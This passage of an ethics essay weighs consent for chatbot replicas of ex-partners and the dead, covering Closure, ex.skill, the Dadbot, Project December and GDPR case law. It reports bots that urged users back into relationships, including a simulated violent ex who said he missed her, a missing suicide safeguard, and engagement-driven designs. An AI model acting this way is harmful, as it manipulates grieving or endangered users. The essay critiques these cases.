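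In the reporter's tests, a bot simulating a man who had vanished after one date said he had been really into her and had panicked. When she suggested another date, it said he would love that. A simulated friend asked how they could become close again. A bot simulating another ex, whom she had described as a violent man who had threatened to murder her, opened by saying how much it missed her. These replies seem more likely to restart a relationship than to end one, at least in the user's mind. Closure warns users before each chat that they are talking to an AI, as fictionalism would require. But when the reporter typed that she was suicidal, the crisis line didn't appear. Iokhimovich called this a bug and fixed it.

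Krueger and Osler had warned that a company that earns money when people keep talking has a reason to prolong their grief, and may design its bots to do so. Iokhimovich denied that Closure tries to keep users talking, though the bots in the tests kept asking friendly questions about how the user had been.

### When asking would be perverse

The best example for the private-use view is a victim who wants to rehearse confronting an abuser. *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2022) explored this with two women who had post-traumatic stress disorder after sexual violence, because real contact with a perpetrator is not always possible or desirable. The women spoke by video call to a deepfake of the perpetrator, made from a photograph, while a therapist controlled the face and supplied the words. Requiring the man's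 consent first would mean someone had to contact him, and would let him veto the women's treatment.

Hoek, Metselaar and colleagues (2024), in *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*, concluded that the patient's interests should outweigh those of the person depicted, provided the therapy is effective and a last resort, a therapist oversees it, and the clinic handles the deepfake carefully. Researchers have not yet established that the therapy works. Hoek and colleagues also warned that patients should never put themselves in danger to collect pictures of the perpetrator.

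This case is a convincing counterexample to a rule that consent is always necessary. It is weaker support for making an ex-partner bot at home, where there is no therapist and the bot usually isn't a last resort. The deepfake also wasn't a faithful replica of the man. The therapist answered with an empathy he might never have shown, to reduce the women's self-blame. This required his face but not his messages.

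A worse problem for the private-use view is that it treats an abuser and the partner who fled him alike. Each lawfully received the other's messages. He could build a private replica of her that forgives him, or practise on it until he finds the words most likely to bring her back. If lawful receipt and private use are enough, his replica is as acceptable as one she makes of him. Defenders who want to allow hers and forbid his have to consider something else, such as the user's purpose or the history between the two people. That seems right, but it means giving up the simple claim that private use needs no further justification.

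### Comparing a replica with letters and imagination

Unlike rereading old messages, using a replica produces sentences the ex never wrote. Defenders reply that imagination does this too, and usually captures how the ex talked less accurately. This is a good reply as long as the user remembers that the ex isn't the one speaking. People who imagine an ex's apology generally know they made it up, but an apology that appears on a screen in the ex's style, with a detail the user had forgotten, can feel like something new from the ex.

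Unlike a letter in a drawer, a replica that uses a commercial model also sends the ex's words to a company. Even the Mazurenko bot was less private than it may have felt, since Kuyda learned what people confided to it by analysing the chat logs. Defenders can point out that most people's messages already sit on some company's servers, and that a user concerned about privacy can run a model at home. This may reduce quality only modestly, since the most convincing replica in Shi and colleagues' experiment used a small model. But storing the archive at home does not keep the messages private if the software sends excerpts to a model elsewhere. A local archive also removes a safeguard because, as Wellyanto and colleagues observed, a messaging platform cannot enforce consent for access to it.

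In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) rejected "sexual fantasy" as a defence for making such images, since a digital file can spread on purpose, by accident or through hacking. Unlike a fantasy, a replica can also spread in these ways, especially one as small as an ex.skill profile.

Defenders answer that the original messages can leak too, and might do more damage because they are real. On this view, the wrong lies in sharing the replica, as with old love letters, and the risk of sharing calls for precautions rather than permission. This is partly convincing, since nobody asks an ex before keeping a diary about them. But unlike leaked letters, a leaked replica can generate messages the ex never wrote, including sexual or humiliating ones, and anyone with a copy can use it to deceive the ex's family.

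Showing the replica to a friend is harder to defend, because the comparison with private thought no longer applies and the friend may not know which parts are invented. People often read old messages aloud to friends, but this does little to justify sharing a replica, since some of those readings are also betrayals.

The view is therefore most defensible in a narrow case, where the user obtained the messages honestly, runs the whole system on their own machine, keeps it to themselves, treats its answers as fiction and deletes it after a while. The time limit matters because laptops get sold, stolen and inherited, and because someone who made a replica to say goodbye may later want to use it for something else. A home-made ex.skill replica that runs on a commercial model doesn't run entirely on the user's machine, and neither does a Closure chat, though Closure has far less of the ex's information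 to expose.

Even the narrow version leaves open whether the ex is wronged if the file could never leave the machine and the ex could never find out. Defenders would say that nothing has happened to the ex. Anyone who thinks the ex has been wronged has to object to making the replica itself, whatever happens to it afterwards.

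## The view that the person simulated must agree

The hardest case for people who think consent is always necessary is an ex-partner bot that stays on one laptop and that only the user sees. They can point out that a landlord who secretly reads his tenant's diary wrongs her even if he tells nobody and she never finds out. But the ex sent the user the messages, so supporters of consent have to explain what the user is taking that the ex didn't give.

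Whether the person simulated must agree depends partly on who controls the replica. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses programs that learn from one person's data to simulate that person in new situations, such as chess engines that play like a particular person. It distinguishes four roles: the target whom the model imitates, the creator who builds it, the operator who runs it, and the interactor who deals with it. Someone who makes a replica of themselves to answer email is target, creator and operator at once, so consent is hardly an issue. The user of an ex-partner bot is creator, operator and interactor. The ex is only the target and has no say at any point, even though the replica deceives nobody.

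### Speaking for oneself

People decide how to present themselves, and to whom. In a live conversation they can dodge a question, change their mind halfway through or leave. Someone who uses a replica of their ex gets an answer to every question, in the ex's manner, even after the ex has chosen to stop answering.

Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, explored a more ambitious version of this complaint. They started from the philosopher Derek Parfit's theory that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees and includes shared memories, beliefs and character. An advanced replica might then carry a "sliver" of the person, which could give that person a special claim over it. Karpus and Strasser left open whether anything without conscious experience can have such a connection, and admitted that the conclusion may seem absurd, since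 a book could pass on a sliver of its author too. A consent rule doesn't depend on this theory, because an ex can object to someone making up answers in their name without believing that the replica carries any part of them.

A private bot that simulates an ex doesn't harm the ex's reputation. Supporters of consent can reply that the user is also an audience, and the one the ex most deliberately stopped talking to. This objection is reasonable, and strongest when the user takes the bot's words as the ex's own, but people don't usually get to control how a former partner pictures them.

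### Thoughts the person never shared

A replica might also reveal something the ex kept private, such as having fallen out of love months before leaving. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) illustrates this problem with the American retailer Target, whose software inferred pregnancies from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father complained that the store was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, and later learned that she was pregnant. No single purchase revealed her pregnancy, and agreeing to share her purchases would not have meant agreeing to share what the software inferred from them.

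McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagined someone preparing for a first date by practising repeatedly on a model of the other person until it goes well. The model might contain information about the other person that no human could work out unaided. Getting to know someone also normally involves revealing something about yourself, but here only one side is exposed. They thought the lack of consent was especially clear in this case because the technique works better when the other person doesn't know about it. An ex is in much the same position if the user rehearses on a replica before getting in touch.

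This argument supports requiring consent even for private use, because the user gets something the ex never sent. But it depends on the replica being accurate. Digital twins have tracked the differences between individuals only weakly, so a replica's account of the ex's secret feelings may well be wrong, in which case it doesn't expose anyone's thoughts. The argument will get stronger if replicas become more accurate.

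### False and degrading speech

A user can make a replica beg, confess to an affair or play out a sexual scene. McIlroy-Young and colleagues asked what harm students do to a teaching assistant by verbally abusing a model of that person, but did not answer the question. One possible answer is that using a real person's manner of speaking as a toy is disrespectful, even if the person never hears of it.

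The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm asked why, if someone may paint their boss, pin the picture to the bedroom door and throw darts at it, they may not do the same with a replica. They replied that a replica is hard to keep private, and that recreating how someone functions is different in kind from attacking a picture, not least because it takes more personal data. The first reply concerns the risk of a leak. As for the second, they don't quite explain why the difference matters if the boss never finds out. Elsewhere they discussed a bot of John Stuart Mill that argues for tyranny, and suggested that making it might be permissible but that a good person would avoid it. The same may be true of making a private replica of an ex that grovels on command.

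Disrespect is a reason to rule out degrading uses, but it doesn't show that every replica needs consent. False statements are a broader worry because the user may not have asked for them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues pointed out that such statements could do more damage as replicas improve. People tend to believe a good imitation, but they blame a poor one's mistakes on the software.

### Messages outside their setting

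Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed the theory of contextual integrity in the 2000s. She argues that people breach privacy when they take information out of the setting whose norms it was shared under. To judge a flow of information, she considers whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer.

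If a company runs the language model, an ex-partner bot easily fails this test, because the company now receives what the ex said in confidence. If the model runs on a laptop that shares no data, the recipient is the same person as before and only the terms have changed. Suppose the ex once wrote that they were scared of turning into their father, wanting comfort from someone they loved. That person is now using the message to make software sound like the ex.

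This is probably the most convincing objection to the private bot, but it relies on a norm that couples have hardly had time to form. Rereading the same message after the break-up also takes it outside the relationship, and most people accept that. Nissenbaum allows a new practice to override an old norm if it serves the values of the setting better. A user could try to justify a bot made to say goodbye on these grounds, but would find it harder to justify one made to win an argument.

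### Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions

In 2024 Danaher and Nyholm proposed a test meant to be acceptable to people with very different moral views. A replica is permissible, they argued, if it meets five conditions:

- The person simulated has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It does at least a little good.
- Other people who deal with it know what it is.
- Someone has taken suitable steps to limit the harm.
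- The situation doesn't call for the real person.

An ex-partner bot made in secret fails the first condition but can easily meet the next two, since mild amusement counts as a good and the user knows it is a bot. Danaher and Nyholm thought the fourth would be the hardest to meet, because digital files are so easy to copy. Their example for the fifth is someone too busy to talk to their spouse in the evening who sends a replica instead, when the spouse wanted that particular person to listen. An apology from an ex seems similar, since much of its value comes from the ex's decision to make it.

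Meeting all five conditions is sufficient for a replica to be permissible, but not necessary, and Danaher and Nyholm did not claim that every replica made without consent is wrong. In *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) applied the test to replicas of Holocaust survivors. They also asked whether someone who duplicates an ex to keep up a connection needs the ex's consent, but left the question open.

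Danaher and Nyholm's default for simulating the dead was to ask the person before they die or else wait, perhaps for about 70 years, as long as copyright often lasts. They thought there might be exceptions for research on public figures. Under this default, Xiaoman, who built ex.skill because she missed her late grandmother, would have had to wait until she was very old, and might have died first.

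A newer paper, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), gives consent a smaller role. Its framework is based on harm and proportionality. "Information permission" is one of four supporting values, and its weight varies between areas such as medicine and entertainment. Nyholm and Kozlovski are among the paper's 23 authors.

### What agreement would have to cover

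Someone who sends a message agrees to let the recipient read it, and probably to let them keep it. The sender is thinking about one reader and one moment. A replica uses thousands of these messages to infer how the sender would respond to things they never discussed. Someone who wrote to a partner in 2015 could hardly have agreed to this, because they had no reason to think of it.

Defenders of private use can answer that a recipient may do anything with a message that the sender didn't forbid, just as chess players study their opponents' published games without asking. McIlroy-Young and colleagues doubted that this argument is enough even for public data, since a model does the generalising itself and may do it better than any human. Many people seem to share the doubt. Wellyanto and colleagues report that when commercial assistants began connecting to private message archives, the strongest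 public objection to one release was that the users' conversation partners had never agreed.

Even explicit consent can leave many questions unanswered. Suppose that Amy, who left Ben a note in Betzler's example, told him he could make a replica of her. She would need to know what data he meant to use, since he might add her voice messages and his own theory of why she left. She would also need to know the purpose, since she might accept a bot that he shouts at for a week but refuse one on which he practises winning her back. She would want to know whether his friends or a company would have access to the replica, how long he would keep it, and what would happen to it if he died. To be able to withdraw her consent, she would need to know whom to tell and what they would delete.

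Danaher and Nyholm would also let her try the replica before anyone else did, veto it, and reconsider if its use changed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a similar agreement with the researchers who trained a language model on his writings. According to Karpus and Strasser, the researchers promised that no third party would get access and that the replica would not outlive him, and they deleted it after he died. Such terms are easier to arrange among colleagues than between two people who no longer speak.

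Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that consent can be properly informed even then, because nobody can foresee everything a model will produce. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks might later have their synthetic voice used to endorse a politician. This is a good argument against open-ended permission but a weaker one against consent with limits, since people who grant a power of attorney can't foresee every decision made for them either. However, an attorney can understand the limits and be held responsible for breaking them. A replica can't, so its user has to do both.

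Withdrawing consent is harder still. Pistilli and Trevelin note that even retraining a model without someone's data may leave traces of it, though this applies most clearly to a large model trained on many people's data. If Ben had trained a small add-on with Amy's messages alone, he could delete it, and a written profile is even easier to delete. But Amy would have to take his word that he had no copies, and anyone he had sent one to could keep using it. *Digital twins demand a new social contract* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) argues that ethical conditions need to be backed by enforceable rights over a replica's use, transfer and deletion. Such rights would help Amy only if she knew the replica existed.

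### What people say when asked

The clearest figures on consent are about simulating the dead. In August 2023 Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar now at Seoul National University, surveyed 222 American adults about Catherine, a fictional woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her friends consider using a company's service to recreate her appearance and way of thinking from her texts, recordings and pictures. Eleven percent of respondents found this socially acceptable when nobody knew what Catherine would have wanted, and 27 percent did when her parents agreed.

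Iwasaki then told about half of the respondents, chosen at random, that Catherine had agreed to the replica before she died, and told the rest that she had refused. The replica was acceptable to 58 percent of those told she had agreed and 3 percent of those told she had refused. Iwasaki said in De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) that he had expected a difference but was surprised by its size. When respondents imagined themselves in Catherine's place, 59 percent opposed being simulated and 28 percent would have agreed to it.

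The sample was small and came from online panels, and about a third of respondents were excluded for failing a comprehension question. Still, the gap between 58 and 3 percent is too large to be due to chance. Iwasaki tentatively favours an opt-in rule, under which nobody may simulate a dead person who didn't agree beforehand. If most people would refuse, an opt-out rule would require the majority to say so, and companies could simulate anyone who never got round to it. The argument is even stronger for an ex, who can't opt out of a replica they don't know about.

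There is less evidence about living people. Olteanu and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which participants worried that AI clones would misrepresent, replace or exploit people, but these worries don't show how many would refuse consent. Iwasaki's scenario, which involves a company and a virtual android, also differs greatly from a private text bot of a living person. His results still make it risky for a user to assume that an ex wouldn't mind.

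### Biographers, novelists and satirists

Biographers quote private letters, novelists put former lovers in their books, and satirists invent speeches for politicians. They usually don't need the subject's consent, and if they did, most biographies would be flattering. It seems odd to let a former lover veto a chatbot that only one person will use but not a novel that thousands will read.

Supporters of consent can reply that a book has an author who chose every line and can be held to account for it. Karpus and Strasser drew a related contrast, although they meant books by the person simulated, not books about them. Readers interpret a book's fixed words, whereas a replica generates new words for each conversation and so does part of the interpreting itself. They added that a replica's builders give it as much information as they can find about the person's psychology, but a good biographer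 also uses as much of this information as they can find.

Fixed words can also be attributed to the wrong person. Obituaries of Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, credited him with the phrase "Follow the money". McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that a screenwriter wrote it for the character based on him in *All the President's Men*. Few people would conclude from this mistake that the film needed Felt's permission.

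A better reply is that society tolerates unauthorised books and films because the public gets something in return, such as art or scrutiny of the powerful, whereas a private replica of an ex offers the public nothing. But someone can write a short story in which their ex apologises without asking permission, even if they never show anyone and the public gains nothing from it. The remaining risk is that the user takes a replica's invented apology for a real one. That is a strong reason to warn users and to mark what the software has made up, but a weaker reason to give the ex a veto over a bot that nobody else will see.

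## The view that agreement is not enough

Suppose Ben asks Amy, the partner who left him a note, whether he can make a bot from their old messages, and she says yes. According to two recent arguments, which have little in common, her permission doesn't settle the matter. Pilar Lopez-Cantero thinks that a bot meant to carry on the relationship is a bad product even if Amy and Ben are both happy with it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, worry that Amy agreed to the bot Ben makes today, which may later run on another model, pass to someone else or talk to people she never had in mind. They don't object to replicas as such.

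### A bad product even with permission

López-Cantero explained *The Ethics of Break-Up Chatbots* in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#25 Pilar López-Cantero*. People might want three things from an ex-partner bot: an explanation of the break-up, a gradual way out of the relationship, or a way to continue as if it had never ended. She objects to products that serve the third purpose, and said she wasn't sure she was in favour of the first either.

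Lopez-Cantero calls these products "morally noxious by design", meaning that the fault lies in their purpose, regardless of what happens to a particular user. In one of her examples, a person who can't face a break-up while finishing a big grant application uses a bot to pretend until the deadline that the partner has only gone away. The ex has given permission, and the user knows the bot isn't the ex. She still thinks the product's existence is wrong, though she was unsure whether the user does anything wrong.

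Her first reason is that the user puts effort into an imaginary relationship that can't be worth it. She borrows the philosopher Susan Wolf's idea that a meaningful project has some value of its own and also matters to the person pursuing it. Love can qualify because two people shape each other. A bot can surprise its user, but she thinks it can't take part in a romance any more than a cup can. She admits that this depends on chatbots not being persons.

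One of the hosts asked about someone whose whole life had revolved around the relationship and who would find no meaning without the bot. Lopez-Cantero replied that such a person was already vulnerable, and compared the bot to a rebound, a hasty new relationship with someone who resembles the ex. She doesn't think people on the rebound are doing anything morally wrong. That concession weakens her first reason, because if a rebound is merely a poor substitute, a bot may be one too, and many pastimes are meaningless without being wrong.

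Her second reason concerns power. The philosopher Richard Healy describes breaking up as a normative power, meaning that one partner can change what the two owe each other without the other's agreement. An ex-partner bot keeps answering after the real person has used that power. Users of ex.skill can also overrule any reply. Lopez-Cantero fears that this gets people used to intimacy entirely on their own terms. She considers it the worst feature of these products, partly because feminist philosophers have long criticised the same imbalance between men and women in real relationships.

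Lopez-Cantero argues that Amy's permission would not remove this problem, because to recognise her decision fully, Ben has to feel its weight as well as stop expecting her to pick him up from work. Lopez-Cantero also argues that people shouldn't give up their own power to leave, so Amy can't simply waive it.

As a counterexample, the hosts said that parents can forbid a teenager to drive, but the teenager can still pretend to. Lopez-Cantero pointed out that parents have an authority over children that partners don't have over each other, and said that a child who goes around pretending to drive is mocking the instruction. That may be true if the child does it in front of the parents, but it is less convincing if the child plays a driving game alone in a bedroom, which is closer to Ben's situation. If Amy has agreed, it is hard to see whose decision Ben is failing to respect. The argument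 is much stronger when the ex hasn't agreed, but then it mostly supports the view that consent is necessary.

The third reason is about how people make sense of their own lives. In earlier work with Alfred Archer, Lopez-Cantero argued that the end of love is disorienting and that people can learn from this if they don't rush to escape it. Ben might realise that he had arranged too much of his life around Amy. A bot lets him avoid the question, and she describes three ways in which it could narrow his story:

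- It can push his thinking down one track, which Lucy Osler calls narrative railroading.
- He can trust its account of the relationship over his own, which Ellie Byrne calls narrative deference.
- He can give in to a stock story about love, which Lopez-Cantero calls narrative capitulation.

The stock story she means is that a life without romance is a failure, an assumption the philosopher Elizabeth Brake named amatonormativity. Lopez-Cantero would like people to be able to see some relationships as simply having ended, the way jobs do.

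Deference is the most worrying of the three, because a replica will usually supply a reason for the break-up whether or not it has any basis. But this part of the argument is a prediction about users, and the few available accounts don't all fit it. For example, the ex.skill user who realised that the ex had never been ideal seems to have gained a better story.

### Whether a design can be wrong whatever its effects

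Lopez-Cantero's main analogy is with cigarettes. A couple of them won't give anyone cancer, but an industry that sells them to millions is still bad. The analogy shows that a product can be bad even though many individual uses are harmless, but not that it can be bad whatever its effects. The case against cigarettes rests on how many smokers they kill, and nobody has comparable figures for ex-partner bots.

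An app sold for secretly reading a partner's messages might be a better example for Lopez-Cantero's purpose. Most people would object to it even if it never worked, because of what it is for. So a design can be wrong regardless of its results, at least when its purpose is wrong. But spying on a partner is wrong on any moral view, while wanting to feel close to an ex for another month is sad and very common. She needs her claims about power and oppressive stories to put the two in the same class, and those claims are partly about effects.

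The obvious objection is the fictionalist one that Krueger and Osler made for deadbots, that users know they are playing make-believe. Lopez-Cantero replies that love involves feelings as well as beliefs. Someone who knows the bot isn't their partner can still use it because it feels as if they hadn't broken up, and then their emotions have the wrong target.

People also direct real feelings at characters in novels and films, so this reply needs to explain how a bot is different. Lopez-Cantero offered an explanation when she discussed video games on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Someone who plays a soldier in *Call of Duty* isn't a soldier in daily life and has no such habits to reinforce. Chatting with a bot is very close to chatting with a partner, so habits could carry over without the user noticing. This is plausible, especially for couples who mostly text, and researchers could test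 it. But the argument would be much weaker if they found no carry-over, which is awkward because the wrong isn't supposed to depend on effects.

### Why grief for the dead differs

Lopez-Cantero takes the idea of a continuing bond from research on bereavement and says that scholars have barely explored it for break-ups. Her argument about power gives the clearest reason to treat break-ups and bereavement differently. A widow who keeps talking to her husband isn't disregarding his decision to leave, because he didn't make one. The stock story also differs, since few people consider a marriage a failure because a spouse died.

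Her first reason doesn't separate the cases as clearly. A deadbot is no better able to return love than an ex-partner bot. If that makes it pointless to carry on a romance with an ex-partner bot, it should also be pointless to carry on a marriage with a deadbot. This problem need not arise for a mourner who uses a deadbot to remember someone, but it does for one who uses it to stay married.

### What this would require of developers

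If Lopez-Cantero is right, a developer can't fix an ex-partner bot by getting the ex's consent. The developer would have to change the product. The bot could refuse to resume the relationship, stop working after a set period, and avoid sending messages to draw the user back. Lopez-Cantero shares Krueger and Osler's worry that companies have a financial reason to do the opposite.

Closure's bots would fail the test because they were so ready to start again. Ex.skill is harder to classify. Its warning and its "let-go" command suit a farewell, but users can make the replica as compliant as they like with its correction feature. Because the same few pages of instructions can be used for a farewell or a pretend marriage, a rule based on design would have to rely heavily on marketing and default settings.

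### Permission that covers only the beginning

Shi and DiFranzo would not object to a pretend marriage in itself. They study replicas of the dead, including dead pets, and the tools that could be used to make them. They ask who has the authority to make a replica speak as its circumstances change. Their answer, which they call **relational authority**, is that authorisation is spread across people, records, providers and audiences, and that someone affected by a replica should be able to trace it at every stage. They develop the idea through four cases.

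The Dadbot had the clearest origin. After John Vlahos received a terminal diagnosis, his son James recorded about twelve hour-long interviews with him, which filled roughly 200 pages of transcript. James then wrote a program that matched what someone typed to stories, jokes, songs and recordings he had arranged in advance. The bot stumbled when the archive had no suitable answer, which Shi and DiFranzo count in its favour because it showed where John's words ended. They found no public record of who would inherit the bot, or what would happen if a relative wanted it deleted. That seems forgivable in a family project, since few families write down rules for keepsakes such as photo albums.

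Michael Bommer also took part willingly, but his replica depended on a company. He was a German entrepreneur with terminal colon cancer and the first client of Eternos, a start-up run by his friend Robert LoCascio. According to *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives* (Grieshaber and Hadero, 2024), Eternos cloned his voice from 300 recorded phrases and added his answers about his life and views. The service cost $15,000 and combined an in-house model with others from Meta, OpenAI and France's Mistral. In *Terminally Ill Man Will Leave Behind an AI Powered Talisman* (2024), Eternos promised that people could ask what Bommer would do in certain situations, and that his AI could "even generate new ideas".

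Bommer agreed to all this, and his consent was about as good as consent gets, but he couldn't have known what ideas a later model would generate in his voice. LoCascio said that the rights belonged to the person simulated and could pass to relatives like any other asset. Bommer also couldn't decide for his wife, Anett, how she would mourn. She wasn't sure she wanted to use the replica. Grieshaber and Hadero reported that she instead pictured herself on the sofa with a glass of wine and one of his old sweaters. Bommer told her to think of the replica as something in a drawer that she could take out or leave there.

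### Joshua Barbeau and Project December

The third case is a simulation of Jessica Pereira, who died of liver failure in 2012, aged 23. Nearly eight years later her fiancé, Joshua Barbeau, used some of her old messages to simulate her on Project December, a website that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Shi and DiFranzo found no sign that she had authorised anything like this. Barbeau's authority came from having known her well and having her messages.

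*The Simulation of Jessica* (Fagone, 2021) told the story in the San Francisco Chronicle. Barbeau's first conversation with the bot lasted all night and comforted him a great deal, though the bot called Pereira's sister "our daughter" and made up three childhood nicknames for her, including "General Skankapop". He posted part of the transcript on Reddit under a pseudonym, leaving out Pereira's surname. Her family learned of the bot only when he later asked their permission to talk to the newspaper.

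They agreed, but they didn't all feel the same way. Her mother was glad if it helped him but didn't want to talk to the bot herself. One sister, Amanda, read the transcript and recognised Pereira's bubbly texting style, but doubted that this was a healthy way to cope. She asked whether people would have to grieve again if the AI became unavailable.

Her question was a good one. The site's creator, Jason Rohrer, had made every bot expire to limit his costs, and the first night used up almost half of this one's lifespan. According to *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024), OpenAI later cut off Project December's access to its model, reportedly for breaking its safety guidelines, and the site returned with its own technology. Even if Pereira had agreed to a simulation on GPT-3, it would be unclear whether her agreement covered the technology that replaced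 it.

### The Qiao Renliang videos

In the fourth case, a stranger made a synthetic video of the dead singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. It was one of the synthetic videos of dead Chinese celebrities that spread on short-video platforms in March 2024. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video taken down. It was later reportedly taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that platforms had removed every copy or stopped people from uploading it again.

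Shi and DiFranzo use this case to separate three questions that people often confuse. Viewers can learn from a label that a video is synthetic, but not whether anyone had the right to make it. The family's permission would have settled that question, but it wouldn't have shown that Qiao ever said anything like those words. Neither a label nor permission gives his father a way to complain about the next copy.

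These four well-known cases are reconstructed mostly from press coverage and company statements, which can't show what the families settled in private. They also don't prove that consent is bound to fall short. Bommer could have signed a longer agreement that named his heir, limited the models and set a date for deletion. To that extent, this is an argument for better consent, which supporters of a consent rule already want.

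Even with a longer agreement, a person couldn't consent for anyone else. Shi and DiFranzo illustrate this with the example of a dog that two people looked after together. One uploads photographs and sets up messages in the dog's voice, while the other likes the photographs but can't stand the messages. The dog can't agree to anything, so any solution has to be based on the two people's claims. The friends whose messages are on a mother's phone have similar claims.

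### Consent from the person who has to listen

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, of the University of Cambridge, name some of these roles. The **data donor** is the dead person whose data goes into the deadbot, whether or not they agreed. The **data recipient** holds that data, for example because they received the messages. The **service interactant** is the person meant to talk to the deadbot. Barbeau was both recipient and interactant. Anett Bommer was an interactant for a replica her husband had commissioned.

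The two researchers invented three companies to show what could go wrong. In the most useful scenario, a dying man called Henry secretly makes a deadbot with a service called Stay and pays for twenty years in advance. After the funeral, his adult children receive a link. Simon ignores it and gets a barrage of reminders, including emails written by the bot. Rebecca finds the bot comforting at first, then exhausting, and asks the company to switch it off. The company refuses because its contract was with Henry, who had consented to everything.

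In another scenario, both parents of an eight-year-old boy agree to a deadbot of his dying mother. It corrects him when he talks about her in the past tense, and later starts describing meeting him in person. These fictional stories show how a replica can go wrong even after the person simulated has given full permission, though they can't show how often this happens.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore propose **mutual consent**, under which a company needs agreement from both the donor and anyone it invites to talk to the deadbot. In practice they are much stricter about the invited person's agreement. They reject a ban on replicas of relatives who never consented, partly because a company would struggle to check whether they had. Instead, they want the company to ask the user questions, such as whether the dead person ever said how they wanted to be remembered, though a determined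 user can click through these in seconds. The company can ask the living people it invites directly, and the researchers would let them refuse at the start or leave at any time.

This second half gives little protection to a living ex. Ben makes the bot and is the only person who talks to it, so he clearly consents as an interactant. It would matter if he connected the replica to a family group chat or sent it to Amy's mother. The requirement for the donor's consent matters more here than it does for the dead, since Amy is alive and Ben could ask her.

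### What providers would have to do

Mutual consent would require companies to wait for relatives to agree before contacting them, to stop when asked, and to keep deadbots off social media, where a relative might come across one. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would also limit these services to adults and have companies retire unused deadbots respectfully. Hollanek suggested in the University of Cambridge's summary of the paper that companies might do this with a digital funeral.

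Shi and DiFranzo want each replica to carry a record of who made it, on what basis, and whether the person simulated took part. Users could see whether a reply was a recording, a retrieved passage or something the model had made up. Anyone with a plausible claim, such as a sibling whose messages are in the archive, could ask for a review. The provider would have to keep the disputed material, explain its decision and choose a remedy that fits, such as removing one photograph or pausing the voice. Deleting a replica, exporting its source material and passing it to an heir would be separate choices. They found few signs of such arrangements on the public pages of the 93 services they examined.

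The proposal does not give every affected person a veto, which is sensible, since one resentful relative could otherwise shut down a replica that the rest of the family loves. But it leaves the provider to weigh the claims, and the provider may lose a paying customer if it upholds an objection. An appeal would help only if it went to someone outside the company.

Home-made replicas are a bigger difficulty, because no company takes complaints about a replica that Ben keeps on his own laptop. Lopez-Cantero's argument still applies, because Ben can ask himself whether he is using the replica to say goodbye or to avoid saying goodbye.

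## Who controls private messages in law

Suppose Amy sent Ben 8,000 messages during their two years together, and he kept them all. If he uses them to build a replica of her on his own laptop and shows it to nobody, she probably can't stop him under British or American law, or under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. She has a stronger case if he uses a company's service, and a much stronger one if he publishes the replica. No court seems to have ruled on a replica of this kind, so these answers come from cases about a parish website, a security camera, a novelist's letters and a yacht club.

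Data protection law deals with information about Amy, copyright with the words she wrote, and the law of confidence and privacy with what she expected Ben to keep to himself.

### The household exemption

The GDPR covers almost anything a computer does with information about an identifiable living person. Whoever decides why and how to use the information, called the controller, needs a legal ground, such as the consent of the person it is about. But the regulation doesn't apply to an individual acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". An explanatory note, on the DPO Centre's *Recital 18* page, lists correspondence, address books and social networking as possible examples, provided they have no connection with professional or commercial activity. The UK kept this exemption when it left the EU.

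The leading case concerns Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish. In late 1998 she used her home computer to put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies with mild humor, gave some phone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. She was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450). In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01 Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) refused her the exemption for personal or household activities because an indefinite number of people could read the pages.

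The court was just as strict with a Mr Ryneš, who mounted a camera on his house after attacks on it and filmed two vandals. The camera also recorded part of the street. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*, filming even part of a public space meant he could not use the exemption, which courts must read narrowly. Ben can draw some support from the same ruling, because the court remarked that correspondence stays personal even if it incidentally concerns other people's private lives. In *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the court also refused the exemption to Jehovah's Witnesses who collected information about people while preaching from door to door. It held that an activity is not purely personal if it aims to give an unrestricted audience access to the data or reaches beyond someone's private setting.

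A replica that only Ben uses does neither. Amy could argue that the exemption should be read narrowly to exclude it, because simulating her is far more intrusive than keeping her letters. But the court's tests depend on where an activity is directed, and Ben's is directed at himself. Wellyanto and colleagues add that the exemption only puts private use outside the GDPR, so other laws can still forbid it.

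Work messages are different. In *Mark Harrison v Alasdair Cameron & Anor* (High Court, 2024), a landscape gardener recorded two calls in which a client threatened him and his family, then sent the recordings to staff, relatives and friends. He argued that he was seeking support from people close to him. Mrs Justice Steyn accepted that people must be free to chat with friends about their day at work, but held that sharing a client's recorded business calls went beyond that. She also held that the gardener's company was the controller, because he had acted as its director. So if a manager simulated a departed colleague for the firm, someone in Amy's position would normally have to pursue the firm rather than the manager.

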